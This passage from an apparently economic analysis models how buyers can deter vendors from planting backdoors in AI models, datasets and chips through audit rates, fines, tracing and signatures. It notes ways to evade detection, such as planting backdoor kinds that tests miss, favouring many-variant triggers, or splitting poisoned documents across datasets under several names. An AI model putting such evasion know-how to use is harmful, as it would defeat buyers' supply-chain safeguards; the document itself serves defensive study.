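A vendor that loses 80 by delivering a clean chip wants the buyer to fail. That may describe the state-directed vendor introduced at the start, but a profit-seeking vendor loses nothing when its customer is satisfied. Setting B to zero in the same example cuts the required test probabilities to 0.118 and 0.211, and the budget to 9.8, just over a quarter of what is needed to deter a vendor that wants the buyer to fail.

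The zero-sum assumption also makes the vendor's gain equal to the buyer's damage, but in the running example the gain is only a tenth of the damage. With gains of 2 and 4 instead of 20 and 40, the budget needed to deter a profit-seeker falls again, to 1.2.

The difference between the vendor's gain and the damage can also change which tests the buyer should run most. Suppose one kind of backdoor earns the vendor €2 million and does €5 million of damage, while another earns €500,000 and does €30 million of damage. With a fine of €4 million, the buyer has to detect the first with probability 0.33 and the second with probability 0.11 to deter the vendor. A buyer who ranked the two by damage would test too much for the second and leave the first profitable.

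Each of these games has one attacker with known gains. Saad and colleagues justify this by supposing that most manufacturers are trustworthy and very few are malicious. But a buyer who doesn't know which vendor is dishonest has to test for each kind of backdoor often enough to deter the vendor that would gain most from it. Suppose one profit-seeking vendor in the chip example gains 20 from the first kind and 40 from the second, and another gains 40 from the first and 20 from the second. If the buyer can't tell them apart, it must test for both kinds with probability 0.211, and the budget rises from 9.8 to 12.6.

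### Tests that miss their own kind

Brahma and colleagues assume that a test for the right class of Trojan always finds it. Nan and Brahma instead gave that test a fixed chance of success. In one of their examples, two classes of Trojan do damage of 20 and 10, and the right test works half the time. The buyer tests for the more damaging class on 72 per cent of chips. With perfect tests, their formula gives 60 per cent. The buyer therefore tests for the worst Trojans more often when tests are less reliable. But their manufacturer always inserts a Trojan, so we can't use the model to work out what would deter it from doing so.

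To find that out, we can divide the budget model's probabilities by the running example's sensitivity of 0.6, as in the table. Every row except the last uses the chip example's fine of 150.

| Vendor and test | Test for first kind | Test for second kind | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur, perfect test | 0.588 | 0.632 | 36.6 |
| Profit-seeker, perfect test | 0.118 | 0.211 | 9.8 |
| Profit-seeker, sensitivity 0.6 | 0.196 | 0.351 | 16.4 |
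| Saboteur, sensitivity 0.6 | 0.980 | 1.053 | None is enough |
| Saboteur, sensitivity 0.6, fine of 160 | 0.926 | 1.000 | 57.8 |

With a fine of 150, the buyer would have to test for the second kind with a probability of 1.05, which is impossible, so the saboteur would insert that kind even if the buyer tested every chip for it. The fine has to reach 160 before testing every chip is enough to deter the saboteur, and the budget is then more than 50% larger than with perfect tests. A profit-seeker is still easy to deter with the imperfect test.

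Tests also detect some kinds of backdoor better than others. In published results for language models, they detected backdoors that produce a fixed output better than those that make the model write insecure code. Suppose a buyer has one test that catches 95 per cent of fixed-output backdoors and another that catches 20 per cent of insecure-code ones, and that each backdoor is worth €1 million to the vendor. With a fine of €4 million, the buyer must detect each kind with a probability of 0.2 to deter the vendor. This requires running the first test on 21 per cent of components and the second on all of them, at an average total cost of about €24,200 per component.

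The buyer therefore spends most of the money on the weaker test, even though the better test finds more backdoors per euro when both kinds are equally common. If the buyer ran only the better test, even on every component, the vendor would plant the kind that test misses and never be caught.

### When the budget is too small

A buyer with very little money should leave the milder kinds untested. In the chip example with damage of 20 and 40, a budget of 3 pays for testing one chip in ten for one kind of Trojan. If the buyer spends it all on the second kind, that Trojan is still worth an average of 21 to the manufacturer, slightly more than the 20 it could get from the first. Testing for the first kind is worthwhile only if the budget exceeds about 3.2.

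Brahma and colleagues also found that when the test budget is too small to stop the manufacturer from planting Trojans, a higher fine shifts it towards more damaging ones. Their example has four kinds of Trojan with damage of 20, 40, 60 and 80, a benefit of 100 from a clean chip, tests that cost 40 each, and a budget of 50. They say the manufacturer inserts worse Trojans to make up for the heavier fine.

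The shift is small, however. When the fine doubles from 200 to 400, the formulas give a rise in the share of the worst kind from 22.1 to 23.4 per cent, and in the average damage of an inserted Trojan from 48.0 to 48.9. With equal test costs, the manufacturer inserts each kind in proportion to 1/(F + Vᵢ). As the fine F grows, differences in the damage Vᵢ have less effect on this ratio, so the four shares move towards 25 per cent each.

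The higher fine still raises the buyer's average result from about 30 to about 91, partly because the buyer collects more from each Trojan it finds. At a fine of about 428, the budget of 50 is enough to stop planting. Even a buyer worried about the shift should therefore prefer the higher fine, at least if it receives the money.

A buyer who can commit to its test rates can also steer a profit-seeking vendor towards a milder backdoor. Suppose one kind of backdoor steals credentials and earns the vendor the usual €1 million, while another promotes a product, earns €400,000 and does only €1 million of damage. Each kind needs its own test with a sensitivity of 0.6, and the fine is €4 million. Deterring both takes 0.48 tests per component, but the buyer's budget covers only 0.4.

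If the buyer tests 28 per cent of components for theft and 12 per cent for promotion, theft earns the vendor an average of €160,000 and promotion €83,000, so the vendor steals credentials. Changing those rates to 30 and 10 per cent lowers the average gain from theft to €100,000 and raises the gain from promotion to €136,000, so the vendor promotes the product instead. This shift of two percentage points cuts the average damage per backdoor from €8.3 million to €0.9 million. It is another case of marginal deterrence, using test rates instead of graded fines. A shift this small depends on a quite accurate estimate of the vendor's gains, so a cautious buyer would make a larger one.

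### When the kinds can't be listed

In the chip games, both sides have the same finite list of Trojans. A longer list makes deterrence more expensive. Suppose every kind of backdoor is worth €1 million to the vendor and needs its own test, with the running example's sensitivity and fine. The buyer then has to test a third of components for each kind. With three kinds, this is an average of one test per component, which costs €20,000, and with ten it is 3.3 tests, which cost about €66,700.

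A buyer who can afford only one test per component can raise the fine instead, which also avoids the extra false alarms that more tests would bring. With N equally profitable kinds of backdoor, the smallest fine that deters the vendor is b(N/s − 1), where b is the vendor's gain and s is the test's sensitivity. This is €15.7 million for ten kinds and €165.7 million for a hundred. The same fines are needed when a buyer runs a general test on 10 per cent or 1 per cent of components, respectively.

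Brahma, Nan and Njilla reached a more pessimistic result in *Strategic Hardware Trojan Testing with Hierarchical Trojan Types*. They grouped Trojans into classes with many kinds in each and let the buyer test a chip repeatedly, for a new kind each time. Their manufacturer inserts nothing only when the buyer can run more tests than there are kinds. This result depends on their payoff formula, in which a manufacturer that inserts nothing loses as much as one that is caught, so only certain detection deters it. One of their examples has 45 kinds, each worth 10 to the manufacturer, and a fine of 15. If inserting nothing carried no loss, 18 tests per chip would be enough to deter the manufacturer.

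The classes help show where a vendor would hide a backdoor. Nan and Brahma found that the manufacturer uses a class more often when it contains more kinds, because a test for any one kind is less likely to be the right one. According to their formula, increasing the number of kinds in one class of their example from 5 to 20 raises the manufacturer's use of that class from 51 to 81 per cent. The buyer also tests for it more often, but only on 34 per cent of chips, up from 22. For AI components, this suggests that vendors would favour triggers with many variants, such as abstract topics, over fixed phrases.

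Some differences between backdoors are matters of degree. Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic safeguarding*, modelled an attacker who poisons a neural network's training images and chooses how visible to make the trigger and, in some versions, how many images to alter. The defender estimates the trigger and chooses how strongly to subtract it from incoming images. A stronger attack is easier for the network to learn, but it also gives the defender a better estimate of the trigger. They found that neither side always does best by using full strength.

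Their game has no fines. The attacker's payoff is the share of attacks that succeed, or zero if the network becomes so inaccurate on ordinary images that the defender rejects it. The attacker would also get zero by not attacking, so the defender can limit the damage but can't make attacking worse than not attacking. Kallas and colleagues acknowledge that a zero-sum game leaves out cases where both sides lose, such as when a defence makes the whole system work less well.

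The detection probability is zero for backdoors that nobody has thought to test for, and no fine deters a vendor that knows this. The buyer can still benefit if the vendor is unsure which kinds the tests cover. Suppose there are ten equally profitable kinds and the buyer has tests for only four. If the vendor knows which four, it plants one of the other six. If it considers every kind equally likely to be covered, and the buyer runs all four tests on five of every six components, the vendor faces a detection probability of 0.4 × 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.2 whatever it plants, which is just enough to deter it.

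The buyer runs an average of 3.3 tests per component, the same number it would need if it could test for all ten kinds. Keeping secret which kinds it can detect makes up for the six missing tests, but vendors gradually find out. They learn from each fine that the buyer can detect that kind, and when a backdoor survives for months, they have reason to suspect that the buyer can't detect its kind. The buyer therefore has to keep adding tests, and vendors have to believe that it is doing so.

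## Whether deterrence holds with many vendors

In the games studied so far, the buyer faces one vendor at a time. Saad and colleagues left cases with several attackers to future work. Having many vendors can weaken deterrence in three ways. The vendors share the buyer's tests and its capacity to pursue cases, so the threat to one can depend on what the others do. They also compete with each other for sales, and new vendors can enter the market.

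### Too few tests

Suppose N vendors each deliver one component per round and the buyer can run K tests. To deter them all, the buyer must test each component at the audit rate worked out earlier for a single vendor, so it needs

K ≥ N × b/(s(b + F)).

In the running example, this is a third of N, or 10 tests for 30 vendors. If the buyer has only six tests and spreads them evenly, the audit rate is 0.2 and the detection probability is 0.12. A backdoor is then worth an average of €400,000 to each vendor, so all 30 plant one. The tests catch 3.6 of them on average, and the others do €264 million of damage.

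If the buyer instead announces that it will use all six tests on 18 of the vendors, those vendors face an audit rate of one third, which is just enough to deter them. The other 12 plant backdoors without any risk, but the damage falls to €120 million.

*The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2002) illustrates the same point with taxes. A false claim saves each taxpayer $100 and carries a $1,000 penalty if audited. If the authorities have enough staff to audit 6 per cent of all returns, the expected penalty is $60 and everyone cheats. If they instead use the same staff to audit 12 per cent of people whose names begin with A to M, the expected penalty for that half of the population is $120. That half becomes honest, and the other half cheats as it did before.

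In the general model, people differ in how much they gain from an offence. The best policy depends on the level of enforcement at which each police officer achieves the most. If there are too few officers to reach that level everywhere, the best policy is to reach it in as large an area as possible and leave the rest unpoliced. With more officers, every area should get some enforcement. Two different levels may still work better than one, but using more than two never helps.

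Focusing audits on fewer vendors helps most when many vendors have similar gains, because a small increase in the audit rate can then deter many at once. If gains are instead spread evenly between zero and €2 million, and vendors keep them when caught, each extra percentage point of detection probability adds €40,000 to the expected fine and deters another 2 per cent of the vendors it applies to. Focusing then deters no more vendors, since a detection probability of 10 per cent for all 30 vendors deters six, and so does 20 per cent for 15 of them.

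Lando and Shavell point out that focusing enforcement has no advantage unless people know where it is focused, because otherwise they will assume that everyone faces the same average risk. The buyer should therefore tell the 18 vendors that they are covered, but keep secret which of their components it will test. It must also be hard to leave the covered group. Taxpayers are unlikely to change their names to avoid an audit, but drivers can take another road, and a vendor may be able to sell through a reseller that the buyer doesn't cover.

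### Buying only from covered vendors

Unlike the police, a buyer can refuse to deal with the group it can't cover. Dropping the 12 uncovered vendors prevents the remaining €120 million of damage. The buyer loses the use of their 12 components, but each would have done €10 million of damage, so the buyer should keep only those worth more than €10 million to it.

If the buyer moved those 12 purchases to the 18 covered vendors, those vendors would deliver 30 components, and six tests would again cover only one in five. A shorter list of vendors therefore saves tests only if the buyer also acquires fewer components.

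A buyer can copy one AI model into several projects, which may reduce the testing needed to deter vendors. Suppose the buyer uses one model in five projects instead of buying five models. A backdoor in that model might earn the vendor five times as much, or €5 million, and the buyer would have to test the model with probability 0.93 to deter the vendor. Five separate models would need an average of 1.67 tests in total. But a missed backdoor in the shared model would affect all five projects.

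The buyer could also raise the fine. Six tests are enough to deter all 30 vendors if the fine is at least €7.33 million.

In the running example, however, the obvious solution is to buy four more tests for €80,000. Lando and Shavell acknowledge that focusing has no advantage if the authorities can expand enforcement at a constant cost per officer. They argue that this is often impossible in the short run, because new officers need training, offences can rise suddenly and politicians limit budgets. A buyer of AI components may similarly be short of skilled staff or computing power. With the slowest of the TrojAI scanners described earlier, one machine running nonstop could test only about three object-detection models a week.

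### Too few cases

Even a buyer with plenty of tests may catch more vendors than it can punish, because collecting a fine takes investigators, lawyers and time. Suppose 60 vendors each deliver one component per round. The buyer tests them all but can pursue only three cases per round, which it picks at random from the backdoors it has detected. It rejects every component in which it detects a backdoor, so the vendor loses the gain, but the buyer collects the fine only in the cases it pursues.

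If m vendors plant backdoors, each pays the fine with a probability of about 3/m, capped at 0.6. The value of planting is 0.4 × €1 million minus this probability times €4 million.

| Vendors planting | Chance of paying the fine | Average value of planting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | −€2 million |
| 10 | 30% | −€800,000 |
| 20 | 15% | −€200,000 |
| 30 | 10% | 0 |
| 40 | 7.5% | +€100,000 |
| 60 | 5% | +€200,000 |

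Planting a backdoor becomes profitable once more than 30 vendors do it. No vendor therefore wants to start if all the others are honest, or to stop if all the others plant backdoors. Both outcomes are equilibria under the same tests, fine and legal staff. When all vendors are honest, there is no damage and nobody pays a fine. When they all plant backdoors, the buyer detects 36 per round and collects three fines, while the 24 it misses cause €240 million of damage.

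*Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (2021) finds the same pattern when a government offers people a settlement and can audit only some of those who refuse. If most people settle, a small audit staff is enough to make the rest comply. If few are expected to settle, those who refuse are too unlikely to be audited to be deterred.

In *The dynamics of deterrence*, Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) describe how the authorities can "tip" a situation from a high-violation equilibrium to a low-violation one. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a plain summary of the work, Kleiman explains that adding enforcement capacity can reduce the amount of punishment as well as the number of violations, and that even a temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect.

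In the example, if the buyer can pursue seven cases per round, a vendor that plants a backdoor has more than a 10 per cent chance of paying the fine, even when every vendor does it, so planting is never profitable. The number of fines may rise to seven per round at first, but it falls to zero once vendors stop planting backdoors. The buyer can return to three cases per round as soon as fewer than 30 vendors are planting them. A fine above €8 million would also make universal planting unprofitable, even if the buyer still pursued only three cases per round.

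### An order of priority

A buyer that can't pursue more cases can change which ones it pursues. Suppose it publishes a ranked list of the 60 vendors and promises to always pursue the highest-ranked vendors it detects.

The top three vendors know that the buyer will pursue them whenever it detects their backdoors, so each would lose an average of €2 million by planting one. The next four are also better off honest, whatever the others do. Of these four, the seventh vendor is the least likely to be fined. If all six vendors above it plant backdoors, there is an 18 per cent chance that the tests catch no more than two of them, in which case the buyer can still pursue the seventh. Its chance of being caught and fined is therefore 0.6 × 0.18, or about 11 per cent, just above the 10 per cent needed to deter it.

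The vendor in eighth place can work out that the first seven will be honest, so it faces the same situation as the vendor at the top. The next six vendors can reason the same way. After nine such steps, no vendor on the list has a reason to plant a backdoor, and universal planting is no longer an equilibrium. The buyer can still collect only three fines per round, but it no longer spreads the threat of a fine across all 60 vendors.

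*Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* finds that when the government audits in order of priority, the only equilibrium is one in which it collects a lot. Kleiman and Kilmer report that tipping offenders toward compliance takes less punishment when sanctions are concentrated than when every offender has an equal chance of being punished, especially if warnings come first.

Vendors may not follow nine steps of reasoning about each other, but the buyer can guide them by deterring one group at a time. Kleiman describes focusing enforcement on one group of offenders until they stop, then using the freed capacity on the next group. The buyer could warn the first seven vendors that it will pursue any backdoor it finds in their next delivery. Once those vendors stop planting backdoors, it can warn the next seven.

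The order of the list matters if some vendors, such as those acting for a state, can't be deterred and always plant backdoors. If seven such vendors are at the top, the buyer usually uses all three of its cases per round on them. The vendor in eighth place could then plant a backdoor and earn an average of €169,000, and so could those below it. If the seven are at the bottom, they don't weaken the threat to the vendors above them. Those vendors stay honest, so the buyer can still pursue three cases per round against the seven.

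The buyer might prefer to pursue the most damaging backdoors first. *Strategic Enforcement*, an article on law enforcement, argues that offenders respond to such a policy by scaling down their offences to avoid standing out, until they all reach a level below which they are collectively unwilling to go. The authorities do not punish offences at this level, which the article calls a "safe-harbor zone".

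Whether such a safe harbour exists here depends on the number of vendors. Suppose they have all switched to a milder backdoor that earns €400,000 if undetected, and the buyer picks three of the detected cases at random. With 60 vendors, the backdoor costs each of them €40,000 on average, so they have reason to stop. With 100 vendors, each earns an average of €40,000. The buyer can close the safe harbour by using its published list to choose between equally damaging backdoors.

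An order of priority works only if vendors act separately. If all 60 plant backdoors together, they earn €24 million from the backdoors the buyer misses and pay €12 million in fines. They could compensate the three that were fined and still share €12 million. The same is true if one owner controls all 60 accounts.

### False alarms and limited capacity

We have assumed so far that every flag is right. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, 60 honest vendors produce an average of three false flags per round, which is as many as the buyer can investigate. In 58 per cent of rounds, investigations of honest vendors use up the buyer's entire capacity.

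If these investigations always clear the honest vendor, the published list still deters all 60 vendors. Even the vendor in last place has a 26 per cent chance of paying the fine if it plants a backdoor, because the test has a 43 per cent chance of wrongly flagging fewer than three of the 59 vendors above it. On a longer list, false flags would leave too few investigations for vendors below about 90th place, and those vendors could profit from planting backdoors. If a quick second test halved the false alarm rate, the list could be about twice as long.

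### Undercutting and new identities

Competition makes weak deterrence worse. When the buyer in the earlier example spreads six tests evenly over 30 vendors, a backdoor is worth an average of €400,000 to the vendor that plants it. If a component costs €100,000 to produce, an honest vendor can't charge less than that for long. A vendor that plants a backdoor can give the component away and still make an average profit of €300,000. A buyer who chooses by price will pick the backdoored component, and honest vendors will have to leave the market or start planting backdoors.

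When the fine and the audit rate are high enough to deter a vendor, planting a backdoor reduces its expected profit, so it can't use the proceeds to undercut competitors. If all vendors gain the same amount from a backdoor, competition therefore doesn't weaken deterrence where it already works.

Deterrence is harder if some vendors gain much more from a backdoor than others. A vendor that could earn €10 million from a backdoor would still make €1.6 million from each one on average if the fine were €4 million and the buyer tested every component. Deterring that vendor would take a fine of €6.67 million at the same rate of testing. In the earlier example, such vendors supplied one component in a hundred, but their share could grow much larger under price competition, especially since copying a model costs almost nothing. The buyer should therefore consider possible new vendors as well as its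 present suppliers when setting the fine.

The buyer could test more when a price is unusually low. But most models on public repositories are free, and many honest developers give their work away.

A vendor can also escape the fine by abandoning its identity. If an anonymous account costs €1,000 to replace, its owner loses only that amount when the buyer exposes a backdoor. Even if the buyer tests every component, planting a backdoor is still worth €399,400 on average. To deter this vendor, the buyer would have to make it lose at least €667,000 when caught, for instance by requiring a deposit.

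The other remedies also weaken when identities are easy to create. A vendor on the covered list can open an account that isn't on it. An attacker with many accounts can plant enough backdoors to overwhelm the buyer's investigators, as in the case of the owner with 60 accounts. The buyer needs to know how many separate owners its vendors have before relying on any of the calculations above.

### Evidence from food suppliers

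Food manufacturers often buy from many small farms that may adulterate what they sell. In China in 2008, milk tainted with melamine, a chemical that makes milk appear to contain more protein, killed six infants and made nearly 300,000 young children ill. *Economically Motivated Adulteration in Farming Supply Chains*, by Levi, Singhvi and Zheng, studies how the number of farms affects this kind of fraud.

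In a model of food adulteration, a manufacturer buys a fixed total amount from several identical farms and keeps samples from some of them. It mixes the farms' output and sometimes tests the mixture. If it detects adulteration, it tests the stored samples and fines each farm it can identify as responsible, in proportion to the farm's output. Farms may adulterate before they know the quality of their output, as when they overuse antibiotics to prevent disease, or afterwards, as when they add melamine.

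In the antibiotics case, suppose the manufacturer tests one randomly chosen unit, such as a chicken, with a test that never misses adulteration. The more farms adulterate, the more likely the manufacturer is to pick an adulterated chicken and then test the stored samples. An extra offender therefore makes adulteration riskier for the others, whereas in the example with three cases per round, an extra offender made planting a backdoor safer. The farms reach an equilibrium in which some adulterate and the others don't.

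The number of farms that adulterate depends on whether the manufacturer can trace what it buys. Suppose adulteration earns a farm 1 per unit, the fine is 10 per unit and the manufacturer always tests the mixture. If it keeps a sample from every farm, the formula in the paper gives 4 adulterating farms when there are 50 and 9 when there are 100, so the share hardly changes. If it keeps only ten samples, the formula gives 24 when there are 50 farms and 99 when there are 100.

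When the test is less sensitive to small amounts, having more farms increases adulteration even if the manufacturer can trace everything, because each farm contributes so little to the mixture that its own adulteration barely raises the chance of detection. This effect is limited under full traceability. In the formula for antibiotics, going from two farms to thousands reduces the expected-penalty term by only a third. Tracing fewer farms can reduce it much further.

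If the test is perfect and the expected penalty is low, melamine-type adulteration becomes less common as the number of farms grows. At that penalty, a large farm would almost always adulterate, but some small farms have so little poor-quality output that adulterating isn't worth it.

Levi and colleagues compared their model with data on poultry manufacturers in two Chinese provinces. The average manufacturer bought from 13 farms in Shandong and from 8 larger farms in Guangdong. Across 936 combinations of assumptions, the model predicted on average twice as much adulteration in Shandong. Four of 34 manufacturers in Shandong and 1 of 18 in Guangdong had been involved in adulteration incidents. This fits the prediction, but one more case in Guangdong would have almost eliminated the difference in rates. The calculation assumes that the fine rises with the square of a farm's output, so small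 farms pay less per chicken, which accounts for some of the predicted gap.

The study also compared two dairy companies at the time of the melamine scandal. Sanlu bought milk from 52,000 small farms, mostly through middlemen, and rarely tested it. Bright Dairy bought from 2,335 company-owned or cooperative farms and kept samples from every cow. In the model, the probability that a farm would adulterate its milk was 0.617 for Sanlu and 0.003 for Bright Dairy. Sanlu's products were the most heavily adulterated, while Bright Dairy's passed every official inspection. But the companies also differed in how well they traced and tested their milk and looked after its quality, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of farms.

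More frequent testing did little to help manufacturers with many suppliers. In the poultry calculations, farms used over 60 per cent of the maximum dose once there were more than 20 of them, even when the manufacturer tested the mixture 90 per cent of the time.

Among AI components, the closest parallel to pooled milk is a dataset that combines material from many contributors. The danger may be greater than with milk, because one contributor's documents may be too few to show up in a sample but still enough to plant a backdoor. The parallel is weaker for models that vendors deliver separately, since the buyer can test each one on its own. Levi and colleagues also keep the number of farms and the prices fixed, so their results don't cover undercutting or new entrants.

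### When the number of vendors doesn't matter

If the buyer can increase testing in proportion to its purchases and can punish every vendor it catches, each vendor faces the same audit rate, test sensitivity and fine however many others there are. In the running example, a buyer with 30 vendors needs 10 tests per round, for €200,000, and a buyer with 3,000 vendors needs 1,000 tests, for €20 million. Both pay €6,667 per component.

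The number of cases the buyer can pursue can grow in the same way. If every vendor plants backdoors, planting stops being profitable when the buyer can pursue more than one case for every ten vendors. The buyer doesn't have to employ investigators for all these cases permanently, since they would have nothing to do while vendors were honest. An arrangement to hire outside investigators at short notice would be enough, if vendors believed the buyer would use it.

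The buyer can also end its contract with every vendor it catches, without bringing a case. If losing the contract alone costs a vendor €667,000 or more, this deters it from planting a backdoor however many other vendors do so, and the limit of three cases no longer matters. The threat is less convincing if the buyer would have to drop 36 of its 60 vendors at once and couldn't replace them.

Whether the number of vendors matters therefore depends on how easily the buyer can expand its tests and punishments, and on whether its vendors have separate owners with something to lose. Testing may be the easiest part to expand for AI components, since some of the scanners described earlier can screen many models quickly. Proving who planted a backdoor takes skilled investigators, and the buyer may be unable to fine an anonymous account however many investigators it employs. A buyer with many vendors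 is more likely to run short of investigators than of tests, unless its components need the slower scanners.

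## Tracing a backdoor to its vendor, and sharing tests among buyers

A buyer might test an AI system only after putting its parts together. The system might combine a base model from one vendor, an adapter from a second, and fine-tuning datasets from a third and a fourth. If the test finds a backdoor, the buyer can take the system out of service, but any of the four vendors could have planted the backdoor.

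### The tracing probability

Let t be the probability that the buyer can prove which vendor planted a backdoor it has found. The guilty vendor loses its gain whenever the buyer finds the backdoor, but it pays the fine only if the tracing also succeeds. Planting is then worth

(1 − as)b − a·s·t·F,

so the smallest fine that deters the vendor is

F ≥ b(1 − as)/(a·s·t).

If the buyer in the running example tests every system, the smallest fine is €0.67 million with perfect tracing. If tracing works half the time, the fine doubles to €1.33 million.

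| Tracing probability | Smallest fine, every system tested | Share of systems to test with a €4 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.67 million | 33% |
| 0.5 | €1.33 million | 56% |
| 0.25 | €2.67 million | 83% |
| 0.1 | €6.67 million | No share is enough |

With a fine of €4 million, tracing has to succeed at least one time in six, or the vendor profits from planting a backdoor even when the buyer tests everything.

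### Keeping copies and testing before mixing

A simple precaution is to keep a copy of every component as the vendor delivered it. Once the buyer knows the trigger, it can test that trigger on the base model alone and then on the base model with the adapter. For datasets, the buyer has to retrain the model without some of them. If one of sixteen datasets carries the backdoor, the buyer can train on eight, see whether the backdoor appears, and keep halving the suspect group, which takes four rounds of training.

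Leaving out one dataset at a time fails if several datasets carry the backdoor. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant one, as in the experiments described earlier, and one owner supplies five datasets under different names, with 100 poisoned documents in each. Removing any one dataset still leaves 400 poisoned documents, so the backdoor survives.

Testing each component before mixing avoids most of this work, because the buyer knows whose component it is testing, but it takes more tests. To deter all four vendors with a €4 million fine, the buyer must test a third of each vendor's components, at an average cost of €26,700 per system. Testing finished systems costs €11,100 if tracing works half the time, and it can also find backdoors that appear only when the components are combined.

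The buyer can do better by testing finished systems and then testing the four stored copies whenever it finds a backdoor. If this second round identifies the guilty component 60 per cent of the time, the buyer has to test 49 per cent of finished systems, at an average cost of €9,800. The buyer doesn't have to pay for the second round as long as vendors are honest and there are no false alarms. These figures assume that a test works equally well and costs the same on a component as on a finished system.

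### Signatures

A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds the signing key. *Sentry* (2025) describes how the signing service Sigstore, which developers also use for models and datasets, confirms the signer's identity and records the signature in a log. This makes it hard for a vendor to deny publishing a file. The signature covers only that exact file, so each changed version needs a new signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that current methods are too slow to sign and check very large models at every stage of production.

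A signature doesn't stop the signer from planting a backdoor. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the signer may be a converter rather than the model's original developer. A converter turns a model into a quantized version, which is a smaller copy with less precise weights. People who run models on their own computers often use these copies.

A buyer can check the converter by repeating the conversion and comparing the two files bit for bit. If they match, the converter followed the stated recipe, and the buyer can turn to the original weights or the data that guided the conversion. If they differ, the converter may have tampered with the model, but different software settings can also change the numbers slightly. To treat a mismatch as proof of tampering, the buyer needs a record of the settings or a conversion method that gives the same result under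 all of them.

Hardly any vendor publishes enough for this check. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in a popular quantized format in August 2026, and none recorded everything the check requires. Only 19 stated the version of the conversion software. In a trial on four repositories, they couldn't reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly. Ordinary software is reproducible far more often, with independent rebuilds reproducing over 96 per cent of packages in one version of the Debian operating system.

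### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model and datasets. A buyer can use it to identify which vendors to suspect. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) generated these lists automatically for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The basic fields were always complete, but information about limitations and responsible use was often missing. The paper also cites an earlier finding by Pepe and colleagues that Hugging Face models come with little information about their training datasets. A buyer would need that information to trace a backdoor.

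The researchers generated the lists themselves, so the study measures what vendors disclose, not how many supply a bill of materials. A dishonest vendor can also leave a component off the list. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that builds and signs the list during training and includes a digital fingerprint of the materials. Such a record would make a false account easier to expose later, and a buyer could require it in the contract.

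### Fining every contributor

If the buyer can't trace a backdoor, it could fine every vendor that contributed to the system. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies a similar problem among workers. When an employer sees only what the whole team produced, each member gets only part of the benefit of their own effort, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. The remedy is to cut everyone's pay if the team falls short. The withheld money has to go outside the team, because the members would have less to lose if they shared it among themselves.

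The buyer is outside the team of vendors, so it can collect the fines. If all four vendors pay the full fine for an untraced backdoor, each faces the same penalty as under perfect tracing, and €0.67 million per vendor is enough to deter them when the buyer tests every system. Splitting one fine of €0.67 million among them would not deter them, because each would then risk only €167,000.

A joint fine may not deter a vendor that expects another contributor to plant a backdoor anyway. Suppose the buyer's scanner would catch either both backdoors or neither. The vendor then runs the same risk of a fine whether or not it plants its own backdoor, so even a huge joint fine doesn't deter it. If the scanner detects each backdoor independently, a second backdoor raises the chance of a fine from 60 to 84 per cent. A fine of €0.67 million is then still enough to deter a vendor that loses its gain when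 the buyer rejects the system, but deterring a vendor that keeps its gain takes €4.17 million, up from €1.67 million.

Under a joint fine, honest vendors pay for other vendors' backdoors. Suppose each contributor has a 1 per cent chance of delivering a backdoor despite the threat of a fine, perhaps because it acts for a state or doesn't know the backdoor is there. If every system is tested and the joint fine is €4 million, an honest vendor would lose an average of €72,000 per system with three fellow contributors and about €430,000 with 19. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) likewise finds that small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output.

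A further problem is that Holmstrom's remedy doesn't generally work for vendors that dislike risk, as Rasmusen (1987) shows in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*. He finds that a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one, can work in more cases than any other contract that keeps the money within the team, but few honest vendors would sign one.

A joint fine also gives the buyer more reason to make false accusations, since four fines bring in €16 million, so the vendors should insist that an independent party confirm the backdoor.

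A joint fine is fairer if the contract releases any vendor that can clear itself, for example by showing that the backdoor persists without its component. A converter could let the buyer repeat the conversion. This gives honest vendors a reason to keep good records, which also make tracing easier. If one firm assembles the whole system, the buyer can hold that firm responsible and leave it to recover the money from its suppliers. The firm chose those suppliers and can keep copies of what they delivered.

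### Lessons from pooled milk

*Milking the Quality Test* (Mu, Dawande and colleagues, 2016) studies how a joint test can work when individual tests are expensive. In many developing countries, a milk station buys from 100 to 200 small farmers, some of whom add water, starch or vegetable fat. In the study's Indian figures, the station pays $2.88 for 10 kilograms of pure milk and resells it for $4.68. A thorough test costs $1.80, the station's entire margin.

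In their scheme, the station mixes samples from all the farmers and tests the mixture once. If the mixture is pure, every farmer gets the full price. Otherwise, the station tests a share of the farmers individually and pays each of those farmers according to their own result. When there is only one station, all the farmers deliver pure milk, so the station never has to test them individually. But with the Indian prices, the formula requires the station to threaten to test more than 83 per cent of the farmers.

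The scheme fails when two stations compete, because farmers take their milk to the more lenient one. Each station lowers its standard to attract them, until both accept poor milk. Mu and colleagues show that the stations can restore quality by paying untested farmers according to the quality of the mixed milk. A farmer who joins a lenient station is then paid less because of the other farmers' bad milk. The stations must still threaten individual tests, and with 100 farmers at each, the formula requires them to threaten to test 82 per cent.

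A buyer who tests a finished system and then the stored copies uses the same kind of threat. Marketplaces for AI components may also compete by scanning less if vendors prefer lenient ones. But Mu and colleagues exclude poisons that ruin a whole batch in small amounts, and a backdoor is closer to a poison than to added water. Paying vendors according to a system's average quality would therefore do little to deter backdoors.

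### Many buyers of one model

When many buyers use the same model, a test by one can protect the others. Suppose each of ten buyers has a 10 per cent chance of testing the model, and each test has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a backdoor. If the tests err independently, the chance that at least one buyer finds the backdoor is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46 per cent. If the buyers all use one scanner that gives the same answer every time, only the first test helps, and the chance is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or 39 per cent.

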